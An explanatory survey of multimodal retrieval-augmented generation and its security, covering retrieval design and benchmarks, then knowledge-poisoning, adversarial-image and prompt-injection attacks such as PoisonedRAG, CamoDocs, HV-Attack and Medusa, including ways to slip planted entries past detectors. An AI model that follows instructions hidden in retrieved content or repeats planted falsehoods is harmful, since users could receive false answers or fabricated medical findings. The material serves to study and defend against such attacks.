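# Security of multimodal retrieval-augmented generation: how external image-text knowledge bases expose vision-language models

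## How a vision-language model answers from an external store of images and text

In multimodal retrieval-augmented generation (multimodal RAG), a model searches an external collection of images and text, adds the results to its input, and then answers the user's question. The model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. Researchers call the collection a knowledge base. Each item, usually an image with its text, is an entry, and the text attached to the image, such as a caption, tag, or description, is the entry's metadata. Developers build systems this way because a VLM's weights contain only some of the information people ask for, and adding an entry is far cheaper than retraining the model. However, the answer then depends on the entries, which may be untrusted.

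A tourist might photograph a church and ask a VLM what year it was completed. The photograph doesn't show the date, but the model may recognise the church and remember the date from training, which often works for a famous cathedral. The knowledge a model can draw from its own weights is called parametric knowledge. For a parish church in a small town, the weights probably hold nothing useful, and the model may well produce a plausible year anyway. With a knowledge base, the system can instead find an entry about that church and read the date from it.

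Much of the difficulty is in recognising the church. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 VLMs on questions about people and things in pictures. When they told the models the names of what each picture showed, accuracy on questions that depend on recognition rose by about 39 points. The models had often stored the relevant fact but failed to identify its subject from the picture.

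### From a photograph to a ranked list

An embedding is a vector, in practice hundreds or thousands of numbers long, that a neural network computes from an image or a text so that similar items lie close together. The best-known network of this kind for pictures is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the web. Training pulled the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushed mismatched ones apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

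$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Length drops out. (Some systems use the plain dot product $u\cdot v$, which comes to the same thing once every vector has length one.)

The component that does the searching is the retriever. It embeds all $N$ entries in advance and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, it embeds the query $q$ in the same way and returns the $k$ entries most similar to it:

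$$Z=\operatorname*{top\text{-}k}_{i=1,\dots,N}\;\cos(v_q,v_i)$$

Comparing a query exactly with millions of entries is slow, so large systems use approximate search, which finds nearly the same neighbours in much less time. A top-$k$ retriever always returns $k$ entries, however poor the best match is, so an entry only has to be closer to the query than its competitors. Some designs replace the fixed $k$ with a minimum similarity. *Ask in Any Modality*, a survey by Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), defines the whole task this way, with a separate threshold for each type of content.

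A larger $k$ makes the list more likely to include the correct document, but it can also make the VLM's answers less accurate. *BERAG* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on Encyclopedic-VQA, a benchmark of questions about species and landmarks with answers on Wikipedia. The correct document ranked first for 39.5% of questions, in the top five for 60.6%, and in the top fifty for 84.4%. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, the VLM that read the list, rose from 54.2% with one document to 63.8% with twenty, then fell to 61.3% with fifty.

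So many systems retrieve broadly and then cut. The cutting is called reranking: a second, slower model scores the query and each candidate together, and reorders the list. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Multimodal Retrieval*, write the full sequence as three functions applied in turn to a query $x$ and a database $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{cand}}=M_{\text{ret}}(x,\mathcal{D}),\qquad \mathcal{D}_{\text{sorted}}=M_{\text{rank}}(x,\mathcal{D}_{\text{cand}}),\qquad g=M_{\text{gen}}(x,\mathcal{D}_{\text{sorted}})$$

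The last function is the generator, the model that writes the answer $g$, which is usually a VLM. Reranking can leave it with very little of the retrieved material. *WikiSeeker* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a knowledge base of Wikipedia images and article sections. One reranker chooses the best section, then a second runs over the whole article that contains it, and only one section is kept. That section may not be the one whose embedding matched the query, since the second reranker can prefer a different part of the same article.

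### How the entries enter the generator's input

The standard method is concatenation. The system pastes the retrieved documents $z_1,\dots,z_K$ together with the query and has the generator continue from there, one token (roughly, a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$P(y\mid x,Z)\approx\prod_{j} P(y_j\mid y_{<j},\,x\circ z_1\circ\dots\circ z_K)$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the answer, $y_{<j}$ are the tokens before it, and $\circ$ means concatenation. Implementations differ on the order. Wang and colleagues put the evidence before the query, while *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) appends it after the question. In both cases the generator receives one long sequence, in which the user's words and those of whoever wrote the entries are the same kind of input.

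There is an alternative, and it matters for working out which entry caused an answer. In BERAG, Chen and colleagues run the generator once per document and mix the resulting predictions:

$$P(y_j\mid y_{<j},x,Z)\approx\sum_{k}P(y_j\mid y_{<j},x,z_k)\,P(z_k\mid y_{<j},x,Z)$$

The second factor is a weight for document $k$. The system updates it after every token, giving more weight to documents that made the tokens already generated more likely. The weights show which document the answer relied on, while concatenation provides no equally direct way to tell.

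The answer follows the evidence very closely, at least when a small model would otherwise rely on its memory. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of correct sections in the input of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with seven billion parameters. The model answered 22.75% of questions correctly when none of the sections were correct and 88.46% when all of them were.

### Four ways to build the store

The content embedded for search can differ from the content the generator receives after retrieval. For example, an entry can be retrieved because its image matches the query, without that image being passed to the model that answers.

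#### Image-text pairs with fused embeddings

In this design, each entry has an image and a text, and a single vector represents both. Ma and colleagues embed the image and its caption with CLIP and average the two vectors. They do the same for the query, averaging the vectors for the user's picture and question.

A toy version with three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Say the tourist's photograph has the embedding $(1,0,0)$ and the question $(0,1,0)$. Entry A is another photograph of the same church, with a passage about its construction. Its image embedding is $(0.9,0,0.436)$ and its text embedding $(0,0.8,0.6)$. Entry B shows a similar church in the next town, with a passage about its organ: image $(0.8,0,0.6)$, text $(0,0.5,0.866)$. All these vectors have length one, up to rounding. To fuse, add image and text and rescale the sum to length one. (Averaging gives the same cosine, because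 length drops out.)

$$q=\frac{(1,1,0)}{1.414},\qquad A=\frac{(0.9,\,0.8,\,1.036)}{1.589},\qquad B=\frac{(0.8,\,0.5,\,1.466)}{1.743}$$

$$\cos(q,A)=\frac{0.9+0.8}{1.414\times1.589}\approx0.76,\qquad \cos(q,B)=\frac{0.8+0.5}{1.414\times1.743}\approx0.53$$

With $k=1$, the generator receives only A. The image scores alone were much closer, 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, so most of A's lead comes from its text.

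Multiplying out the top of the fraction shows something the toy numbers hide. Write $q_I,q_T$ for the query's image and text and $e_I,e_T$ for the entry's:

$$(q_I+q_T)\cdot(e_I+e_T)=q_I\cdot e_I+q_T\cdot e_T+q_I\cdot e_T+q_T\cdot e_I$$

The last two terms compare an image with text. They are zero in the example but generally nonzero in CLIP's space, so part of an entry's score can come from its caption's similarity to the user's photograph and from its image's similarity to the question.

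Zhu and colleagues avoid the cross terms. They lay the two vectors side by side instead of adding them, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the query's side:

$$v_q=[\,\alpha\,q_I\,;\,(1-\alpha)\,q_T\,],\qquad v_i=[\,e_I\,;\,e_T\,]$$

Now picture meets only picture and text meets only text. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the score is the plain average of the two similarities, 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B, and as $\alpha$ goes to 1 the search becomes a search by image alone. (Zhu and colleagues also use unrelated networks for the two halves, and adding vectors from unrelated spaces would mean nothing.)

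Systems of this type differ in what they pass to the generator. Ma and colleagues pass the five best images with their captions and the corresponding Wikipedia sections. Zhu and colleagues pass only text. A VLM first checks the retrieved section against the photograph. If the section passes, a text-only language model writes the answer from the question and the section; if it fails, the VLM answers from its parametric knowledge. They use a text-only model because one of the same size as the VLM scored 93.45% when all sections were correct, against the VLM's 88.46%; the photograph helped only when the retrieved text was useless.

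#### Images indexed by machine-written captions

An older and simpler method converts images to text. A captioning model describes every image when the developer builds the index, and the retriever then runs an ordinary text search over the descriptions. The generator receives either the description or, if the system has kept a link to it, the original image. If it receives only the description, it cannot recover what the captioning model left out or got wrong.

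That loss can be large. When Ma and colleagues replaced the user's picture with a detailed machine-written description and gave the models no retrieval, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 57.1% to 14.7%. The figure doesn't carry over directly to a captioned index, because they replaced the query picture rather than a stored one and used a fairly small model to write the descriptions. Still, written descriptions evidently leave out much of what identifies a face or a building. Captions can help slightly when added to an image. *mRAG* (2025) reports that adding a machine-written caption to the query image raised the share of correct first results by one percentage point, but adding captions to the entries as well dropped performance far below plain image-to-image search.

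#### Images and text questions in one shared space

CLIP maps images and text into the same vector space, so a system can compare a text question directly with a stored image, without using a caption. *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) compares this approach with caption-based retrieval and gives Jina Embeddings v4 as a recent example of a model that embeds both kinds of input without separate encoders. With this approach, each image has its own vector, with no text fused into it, and a generator that accepts images normally receives the image itself. A false caption therefore doesn't affect the search, though it may still accompany the image.

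A system can also use an image to search stored text. *ReAG* (Compagnoni, Morini and colleagues, 2025) answers one benchmark's questions by matching the user's photograph against the titles and summaries of Wikipedia pages. Its generator then receives the photograph, the question and text passages from the matching pages. The system is still multimodal, although it uses no stored images for this benchmark.

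#### Screenshots of document pages

Company reports, manuals and scientific papers mix text with tables and charts, and extracting the text by optical character recognition (OCR) is slow and loses the layout. ColPali, a retriever that Abootorabi and colleagues credit with starting this line of work, skips OCR. It splits an image of each page into patches and embeds them. The generator then receives the page image, including any irrelevant content printed on the page.

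*UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025) compares retrieval methods on PDF collections. Searching page images found more of the needed evidence than searching text chunks, but a smaller share of the results was relevant, as expected when each result is a full page. Combining the top five results from each search improved both measures. A single model that embeds text and images jointly matched the others on relevance but found less of the needed evidence. The survey *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025) describes a variant that breaks pages into tables, charts, pictures and text blocks and retrieves those, so the generator receives only part of the page.

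A developer can change what the generator receives without changing the retriever. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) compares feeding the returned images back to the model with removing them from its later turns, using the same search tools in both cases. Wang and colleagues instead pass on only the sentences and image regions that a small selector model rates as useful.

### Where the idea came from, and how researchers test it

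Text-only retrieval-augmented generation dates from 2020. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) extended it to images in *MuRAG*, pointing out that some facts exist only in images. For example, photographs show what hangs on the White House balconies at Christmas, but few people write it down. Their 527-million-parameter model embedded a question, retrieved the four closest items from a memory of captioned images and text snippets, and placed them, including the raw image patches, before the question. It beat earlier systems by 10 to 20 points on two benchmarks. RA-CM3, from the same year, similarly searched a memory of images and text, and could generate both.

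Five benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature.

- WebQA has questions that need one or two images or text snippets as evidence, in its hardest setting out of 1.1 million candidates from Wikipedia. It is one of the two that Chen and colleagues used.
- MultimodalQA, the other, has questions that combine text, images and tables.
- OVEN tests recognition: given a picture, name the matching Wikipedia entity.
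- InfoSeek goes one step further and has about 1.3 million questions about facts, built, according to *MaS-VQA* (2026), on some 11,000 visual entities from OVEN. Its knowledge base covers about six million Wikipedia entities, but most experiments use a reduced version of 100,000 pages.
- Encyclopedic-VQA has 221,000 question-answer pairs, each with up to five pictures, and a knowledge base of two million Wikipedia pages.

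### How much retrieval adds

Ma and colleagues again provide the cleanest recent comparison, because they test the same models on the same questions with and without a knowledge base. One-shot retrieval is a single search with fused embeddings, as in the worked example. In agentic retrieval, a planning model crops the picture and runs several searches until it has enough information. The last column shows accuracy when the researchers supplied the correct evidence by hand.

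| Model | No retrieval | One-shot | Agentic | Correct evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.3 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5 | 47.4 | 52.2 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 54.2 | 55.4 | 58.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.2 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 81.2 |

Every model gains from retrieval, but the size of the gain varies widely. One search adds 18 points for GPT-4o and 0.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is less than the half-point spread between repeated runs. Model strength can't fully explain the difference, because the small Qwen model also gains little. A possible explanation is that many of the pictures show celebrities and OpenAI's models tend to decline to name people from their faces, which would lower their scores without retrieval. The pattern might be different for pictures of churches. Some of the improvement in the agentic column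 comes from the planner, Qwen3.6-27B, which was the same for every model.

The gap between the last two columns is the more informative result. Every model in the table answers more than 80% of the questions when given the right evidence, but the retriever mostly fails to find that evidence. This happens even though Ma and colleagues searched only the relevant pages and neighbouring pages chosen to be confusing, rather than all of Wikipedia. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

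On the older benchmarks, the headline gains mix retrieval with training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 23.7% on InfoSeek unaided. Compagnoni and colleagues add retrieval, with a filter that discards irrelevant passages, and get 28.5%. They then train the model to reason over retrieved passages and get 47.2%. So retrieval by itself contributed about five points, and the other nineteen arrived with the training. Part of those nineteen may be formatting, since the untrained model tends to write long answers where the benchmark expects a word or a number. On Encyclopedic-VQA the proportions reverse. For questions that need a single page, the same model goes from 23.6% to 41.7% with filtered retrieval, and training adds only another three points. (The filter matters, because retrieval can also lower accuracy with no attacker involved.)

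Retrieval helps most on questions designed so that models can't answer them from memory. On *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy rises from 9.5% to 20.4% when it can search by text and by cropped parts of the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rises from 8.0% to 18.8%. Accuracy more than doubles for both models, but they still answer about four in five questions incorrectly.

### A fixed collection or the live web

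The benchmarks above mostly assume a fixed collection, typically a snapshot of Wikipedia. Much current work has moved to the live web. *Visual-Seeker* (2026) lists the need to build a knowledge base beforehand as a limitation of ordinary RAG, and *ProMSA* (2026) notes that developers have built multimodal search agents (models that decide when and what to search) mainly for general web search. Commercial models now come with built-in search, and *MERRIN* (2026) tests several from OpenAI and Google with it turned on. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) tests models with text search, then adds image search.

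*Search-RSI* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents score 79.6% on InfoSeek with GPT-5.5 and 78.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, both using search tools. These scores are far higher than the older ones from Compagnoni and colleagues, but the two sets aren't comparable because a language model graded the newer answers, while the older scores follow InfoSeek's official scoring. *Search-RSI* also gives no score for either model without search, so it is unclear how much of the 79.6% came from parametric knowledge.

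Only one model, Qwen3.6-27B, allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of source. Ma and colleagues ran it in the same agentic framework on both, and its accuracy was 46.5% with no retrieval, 53.5% with the fixed knowledge base and 54.8% with the web. The web's lead is small, given that web results varied by up to a point between runs. It also depended on reverse image search, which finds pages that contain a similar picture. Without it, accuracy fell to 48.7%. Without image search, accuracy on questions whose answer exists only in some other photograph fell from 62.2% to 30.8%.

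Web search can't always replace a fixed collection. Lv and colleagues generated training questions from a knowledge graph and looked for the supporting facts with a live search engine. For 18.4% of the questions, at least one necessary fact was missing from the top ten results, typically a relation between two obscure entities on a page that the engine ranked low. A hospital's scans or a manufacturer's internal manuals aren't on the public web, so a system that answers from them has to build and maintain its own index.

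## Which parts of the system an attacker can reach

The people who run an index seldom write all of its entries themselves. They copy encyclopedia articles, import suppliers' files or let users upload pictures, and anyone who can add to one of these sources can partly influence the answers. A system's attack surface is all the places where an outsider can influence it or extract information from it. Retrieval adds five such places to a VLM: the stored images, the stored text, the user's picture, the retriever, and the answers.

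An attacker who alters a stored image can affect both retrieval and generation. The retriever compares the image's embedding with the query's, so the alteration can change which questions retrieve the image. If the generator then receives the image, it can also be given false information, such as a wrong date on a photographed plaque.

Most systems keep their facts in stored text, so if an attacker changes the year in a caption, the wrong year can appear in an answer. When a system fuses image and text embeddings, the text also affects which questions retrieve the entry.

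The user's picture is part of the query. Altering it moves the query's embedding towards different entries, and no entry has to change.

The retriever is usually a model the developer downloaded, and an attacker could publish a tampered version. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warns about manipulated third-party models in general, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Even an untampered retriever can help an attacker if its weights are public, because the attacker can compute the embedding of a planned entry before planting it.

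Attackers can extract information through the system's answers. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its entry *RAG Databases* covers attackers who simply prompt the service to retrieve stored data, which can include most of an organisation's internal documents. Pictures can leak in subtler ways. For example, *MrM* tests whether an outsider can work out that a particular item is in a multimodal collection.

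### What counts as knowledge poisoning

Knowledge poisoning means adding or altering entries so that the system gives wrong or attacker-chosen answers. The model stays the same. If someone changes 1847 to 1874 in the entry for the tourist's parish church, the next visitor who asks will probably be told 1874. Once an editor has restored the entry and the system has re-indexed it, the answers will be correct again.

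In training-data poisoning, an attacker plants false examples in the data that a model will learn from. The effect ends up in the weights, so deleting the examples afterwards doesn't remove it. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. Attackers can create one by poisoning its training data or by tampering with the weights. Both methods require them to compromise the generator or the retriever, which is hard when a company like Google or Meta has released it. An attacker who plants an entry in the knowledge base doesn't need to compromise either model.

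Retrieved content can also contain instructions that the model follows, which is called prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives the example of a job applicant whose résumé contains an instruction to recommend the candidate, hidden in white text on a white background. The screening system indexes the file, and the model later follows the instruction. A planted falsehood needs no instruction, since the model only has to repeat it, and it can be hard to spot because a wrong date looks like any other date. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers both because an attacker gets them into the index the same way.

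In one hybrid attack, which MITRE calls *False RAG Entry Injection*, text inside one entry imitates a separate document so that the model treats it as another search result. Monitoring tools can miss the false document, and an operator can't delete it directly because it has no entry of its own in the index.

A volunteer who mixes up two churches can accidentally cause the same wrong answer. OWASP also counts such accidents as data poisoning, while the attack papers use the term only for deliberate changes. A mistake affects whichever questions happen to retrieve it, whereas an attacker designs an entry to be retrieved for chosen questions and can plant several that agree with each other.

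### PoisonedRAG and its successors in text

The usual starting point is Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. They consider an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer, for instance that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and who can add a few texts to the collection. For target questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ with chosen answers $R_1,\dots,R_M$, the attacker looks for a set of planted texts $\Gamma$ that maximises

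$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean collection, and $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ is the list of $k$ texts that the retriever returns after the planted texts are added to the collection. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer and 0 otherwise. The expression is the share of target questions that get that answer, which Zou and colleagues call the attack success rate.

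Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the $k$ that the retriever returns, and the generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when it sees that text alone. These conditions can conflict because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which would be retrieved first but contains no answer. They therefore build each text from two parts, one for each condition.

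The experiments assume that the attacker can't read the collection or query the language model, and they test two levels of access to the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a product uses a public retriever by default, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no parameters and can't query the retriever. Even then, planting five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of target questions. The language models tested, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old.

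More recent models are still vulnerable. Many earlier attacks copy the target question into the planted document, so a simple detector can spot the overlap. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) leaves the question out, mixes false passages with harmless ones, and alters some words so that the planted documents don't sit suspiciously close together in embedding space. The attacker has no access to the victim's retriever or generator and uses a different, public embedding model as a stand-in.

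Jung and colleagues tested *CamoDocs* against seven defences, with ten planted documents per question. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of Wikipedia questions, the attack made GPT-5.4-mini give the attacker's answer an average of 61.8% of the time across the defences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 55.1% of the time. PoisonedRAG, another attack, averaged 44.8% and 42.6% on the same models. Most of the difference comes from one defence, a detector that looks for copies of the question, which cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on GPT-5.4-mini to 9.2% but left that of *CamoDocs* at 75.5%. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample.

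Making the poisoned documents less similar to the question lowers the risk of detection but can also weaken the attack. On two other benchmarks, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, *CamoDocs* did worse on average than PoisonedRAG against all three open models that Jung and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-8B on MS-MARCO, *CamoDocs* averaged 25.0% and PoisonedRAG 45.4%. Putting the question back into the documents raised the *CamoDocs* average to 50.1%, but its success against the detector fell to 10.2%.

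Ten documents per question is also a generous allowance. In these experiments at least half of the retrieved documents could be false, which defeats any defence that assumes most of them are true. The strongest defence, TrustRAG, held *CamoDocs* to 23.9% on GPT-5.4-mini, but it works by deleting suspicious documents, and many of the documents it deletes are good. On NeoQA, a benchmark about invented events that no model can have memorised, it removed 91% of the retrieved documents when there was no attack, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%.

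### What images add

Text can only be changed in whole words or word fragments, so to move a document's embedding, Jung and colleagues had to swap one for another, estimate the effect, and discard swaps that made the text too odd. The results still read strangely. Their average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was about 401 with this readability filter and 739 without it.

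Pixels can change by tiny amounts, and the changes add up. Write $s(x)$ for the similarity between the embedding of a picture $x$ and that of some target. For a small alteration $\delta$,

$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\sum_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\,\delta_j$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest possible gain under this approximation is

$$\epsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

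Every pixel value contributes to that sum, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 of them. Researchers usually write $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the brightness range, so 8/255 allows each value to move by about 3% of that range. Most people would probably not notice this change, but it can be enough to reorder a ranked list. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *HV-Attack* that even random changes of up to 64/255 barely affected a retriever trained for its task.

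An entry with two parts also gives the attacker two places to work. In the church example with fused embeddings, the correct entry A scored 0.76. Suppose an attacker plants an entry C whose picture is nearly identical to the tourist's photograph, with image embedding $(1,0,0)$, and whose text gives the wrong date, with embedding $(0,0.6,0.8)$. Then

$$\cos(q,C)=\frac{1+0.6}{1.414\times1.414}\approx0.80$$

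C ranks first even though its text matches the question less closely than A's (0.6 against 0.8), because its image makes up the difference. This gives the attacker more freedom in what the text claims. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses an altered image to get the entry retrieved and puts the misinformation in the text. In *How to Make Medical AI Systems Safer*, the attackers instead make the image and text contradict each other.

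A filter that reads text will miss words that exist only as pixels. This matters most for collections of page screenshots. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) studies how to poison such collections with a single image. White text on a white page, a trick used in résumés, has the opposite effect, because a text extraction tool reads it but a screenshot doesn't show it. Attackers can also hide instructions in pictures, a route that *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security vendor Invicti, describes as mostly undefended.

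### Changing only the user's picture

All the attacks so far add something to the knowledge base. But the ranking depends on the query as much as on the entries, so an attacker can also change which entries are retrieved by altering the query image. The entries remain true, and someone inspecting the knowledge base would find nothing wrong. However, the attack affects only the person who submits the altered image, and the attacker is limited to entries already in the knowledge base.

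Luo and colleagues alter the picture to make answers worse, rather than to produce a particular wrong answer. They do this in two stages, both limited to 8/255. They first push the picture's embedding away from a description of what it shows and towards a description of the least similar image in the collection. Then they push it away from the user's question and towards a passage that belongs with that other image. The attack requires the retriever's weights, the user's question and the ability to see some of the collection, but it works without write access or access to the generator's internals. In one of their examples, the retriever returned passages about winter sports.

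On the 5,046 test questions of OK-VQA, a benchmark about everyday photographs, the system searched 169,306 text passages with a CLIP retriever trained for the task. Before the attack, at least one of the top five passages contained the correct answer for 74.6% of questions, and the attack reduced this to 31.8%. The accuracy of BLIP-2, an older open VLM, fell from 44.6% to 31.3%. The accuracy of LLaVA, another open VLM, fell less, from 67.3% to 57.8%. The attack did far more damage on a thousand InfoSeek questions, where the system searched two million image-text pairs with a CLIP retriever that lacked the extra training. The share of questions with a correct answer in the top five fell from 43.3% to 2.3%, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 29.8% to 10.5%.

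Part of the accuracy loss has nothing to do with retrieval. Luo and colleagues give the retriever one altered copy of the picture and the generator another, with noise from an earlier method designed to confuse vision models in general. On OK-VQA, that noise alone only lowered the fine-tuned retriever's score from 74.6% to 72.7%, but BLIP-2's accuracy still dropped by six points, compared with thirteen under the full attack. So perhaps half of the loss comes from the wrong evidence and half from the generator failing to process the picture properly.

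Using two copies also makes the threat model less realistic. In an ordinary service, the user uploads one file and both components receive it, so an attacker who can give each component its own version must already have access inside the pipeline. Older methods that compute a single alteration are closer to the ordinary case, and the best of them brought BLIP-2 down to 36.3%.

In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pursued a harder goal, which was to get a specific false diagnosis from a system whose internals the attacker doesn't know. They took 100 chest X-rays that the system had classified as normal and altered them so that the retriever would return reports of pneumonia or, in a second task, of oedema (fluid build-up). Each task had its own collection of 2,000 text reports, half describing the disease and half normal. Because the attacker can't inspect the retriever, the researchers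 optimised each image against several other image-text models at once, hoping that an alteration that worked on all of them would also work on the retriever. They suggest that a patient could use such an attack to fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis and claim money from a hospital or an insurer.

The table gives the percentage of X-rays for which LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, produced a pneumonia report, for three retrievers.

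| Largest change per pixel value | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98 | 14 | 48 |
| 4/255 | 95 | 35 | 53 |
| 8/255 | 98 | 63 | 66 |
| 16/255 | 98 | 57 | 76 |
| 32/255 | 99 | 87 | 93 |

Shang and colleagues report an average success rate above 90%. That holds only for this model and this disease, in the bottom row, where pixel values may change by up to an eighth of the brightness range. With the general-purpose LLaVA, or with oedema, the average at the same size of change is 82% to 83%. The PMC-CLIP column probably reflects a fragile retriever more than a good attack, since the two older methods in the comparison reached 93% and 96% on it at 8/255. The MONET results are stronger evidence that *Medusa* works on unfamiliar retrievers, because it reached 63% there, while the older methods reached 2%.

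The researchers also cleaned the images before passing them to the system, by randomly resizing them, reducing their colour depth, or running them through networks meant to remove the attack's noise. The attack still succeeded 43% to 57% of the time with LLaVA-Med and 39% to 51% with LLaVA. The researchers used a language model to classify each report as a success or failure, and its labels matched those of medically trained annotators on 96.6% of a sample of 500.

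In this set-up, half of each collection describes the target disease, which helps the attacker because the altered picture can land near any of a thousand suitable reports. A real archive covers many conditions, so a much smaller share of its reports would describe any one of them.

### Who can write to a real collection

Changing a stored image or text requires write access, but often only to a source that the system copies. According to MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, an attacker can break into the victim's systems or abuse the process that feeds documents into the index. The second route requires knowing what the system indexes. Public documentation or the references in the system's own answers may reveal this, according to MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*.

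Open encyclopedias are the obvious case, because anyone can edit them and most of the benchmarks use them. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study of training-data poisoning, which conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The estimate doesn't cover how long an edit would last before someone reverted it, but for a fixed snapshot, timing matters more than duration. An edit that stands for only ten minutes stays in the knowledge base until the next copy if the operator copies the site during that time, while an edit that stands for a month between two copies never gets in.

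Attackers don't need to hack online shops either, since sellers on many marketplaces supply their own photographs and descriptions. A seller who wants a shopping assistant to favour one product already has an account. Attackers can also reach systems that crawl the web, and Zou and colleagues mention fake news posts and purpose-built websites as ways to do this. The attacker controls the page completely, but it enters the knowledge base only if the crawler visits it and the operator keeps it.

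Hospital archives are harder to reach, so the medical papers have to assume that an attacker has a way in. *How to Make Medical AI Systems Safer* simulates a partly open collection that accepts periodic updates from users or automated pipelines. Some real systems may work this way, but a simulation can't show how many hospitals would index an outsider's scan without checking it. OWASP also lists insiders, along with unverified data providers, as sources of poisoned data. An employee who can file an image and a report already has all the access such an attack needs.

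### Recorded incidents and official guidance

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models is the closest thing to a record of real cases. OWASP (2026) based the current edition, dated August, partly on real-world incidents. Invicti reports that there were 7,714 of these incidents, taken from public vulnerability databases, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The entry that covers retrieval, "vector and embedding weaknesses", ranked ninth, one place lower than in 2025.

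Three quarters of the score behind the ninth-place ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from incidents, so the ranking isn't a count of attacks. A vulnerability database isn't one either, because it records reported weaknesses whether or not anyone exploited them. Neither Invicti nor SC Media describes an incident involving a multimodal knowledge base. *HV-Attack*, *Medusa* and, on the text side, *CamoDocs* are laboratory demonstrations on systems that the researchers assembled themselves. They show what an attacker with a given kind of access could achieve, but they can't be used to estimate how often anyone tries.

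Official advice on retrieval is mostly about access and origin. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends separating each group's data in the index, accepting data only from verified sources, reviewing combined datasets, and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. All of this applies to pictures, but the entry hardly mentions them. Its poisoning example is a résumé, and the text-extraction tool it proposes for detecting hidden content would not catch a misleading photograph. The 2026 edition leaves the entry's scope unchanged, according to Invicti, and covers instructions hidden in images under prompt injection. A picture that misleads without giving any instructions does not fit well under either entry.

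MITRE's catalogue describes attack techniques that range from finding out what a system indexes to extracting its contents. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, lists the same techniques but doesn't yet link them to the digital objects it uses to match attacks with countermeasures. OWASP also maps its ten risks to the general framework for managing AI risk from NIST, the American standards institute, and to NIST AI 600-1, which applies that framework to generative AI.

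### What attackers aim for, and how researchers score them

A targeted attack tries to produce a particular answer, while an untargeted one only tries to make the answer wrong. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues) distinguishes local poisoning, which plants misinformation for a specific query, from global poisoning, which is meant to disrupt answers across many queries. Attacks also differ in how many planted entries they need, and *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs only one for a target query. An attacker who wants the contents of the collection may not care whether the answers are right.

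"White-box" and "black-box" describe what an attacker knows about one component, so a single attack can be both, as *HV-Attack* is. The terms don't cover whether the attacker knows the question in advance, which is also important. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* calls it unrealistic to assume so, and this is probably right for questions about a patient's scan. But an attacker could guess the common questions about a popular product or a famous building fairly well.

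| Attack | What changes | Retriever | Generator | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Stored text | White-box or black-box | Black-box | Chosen answer |
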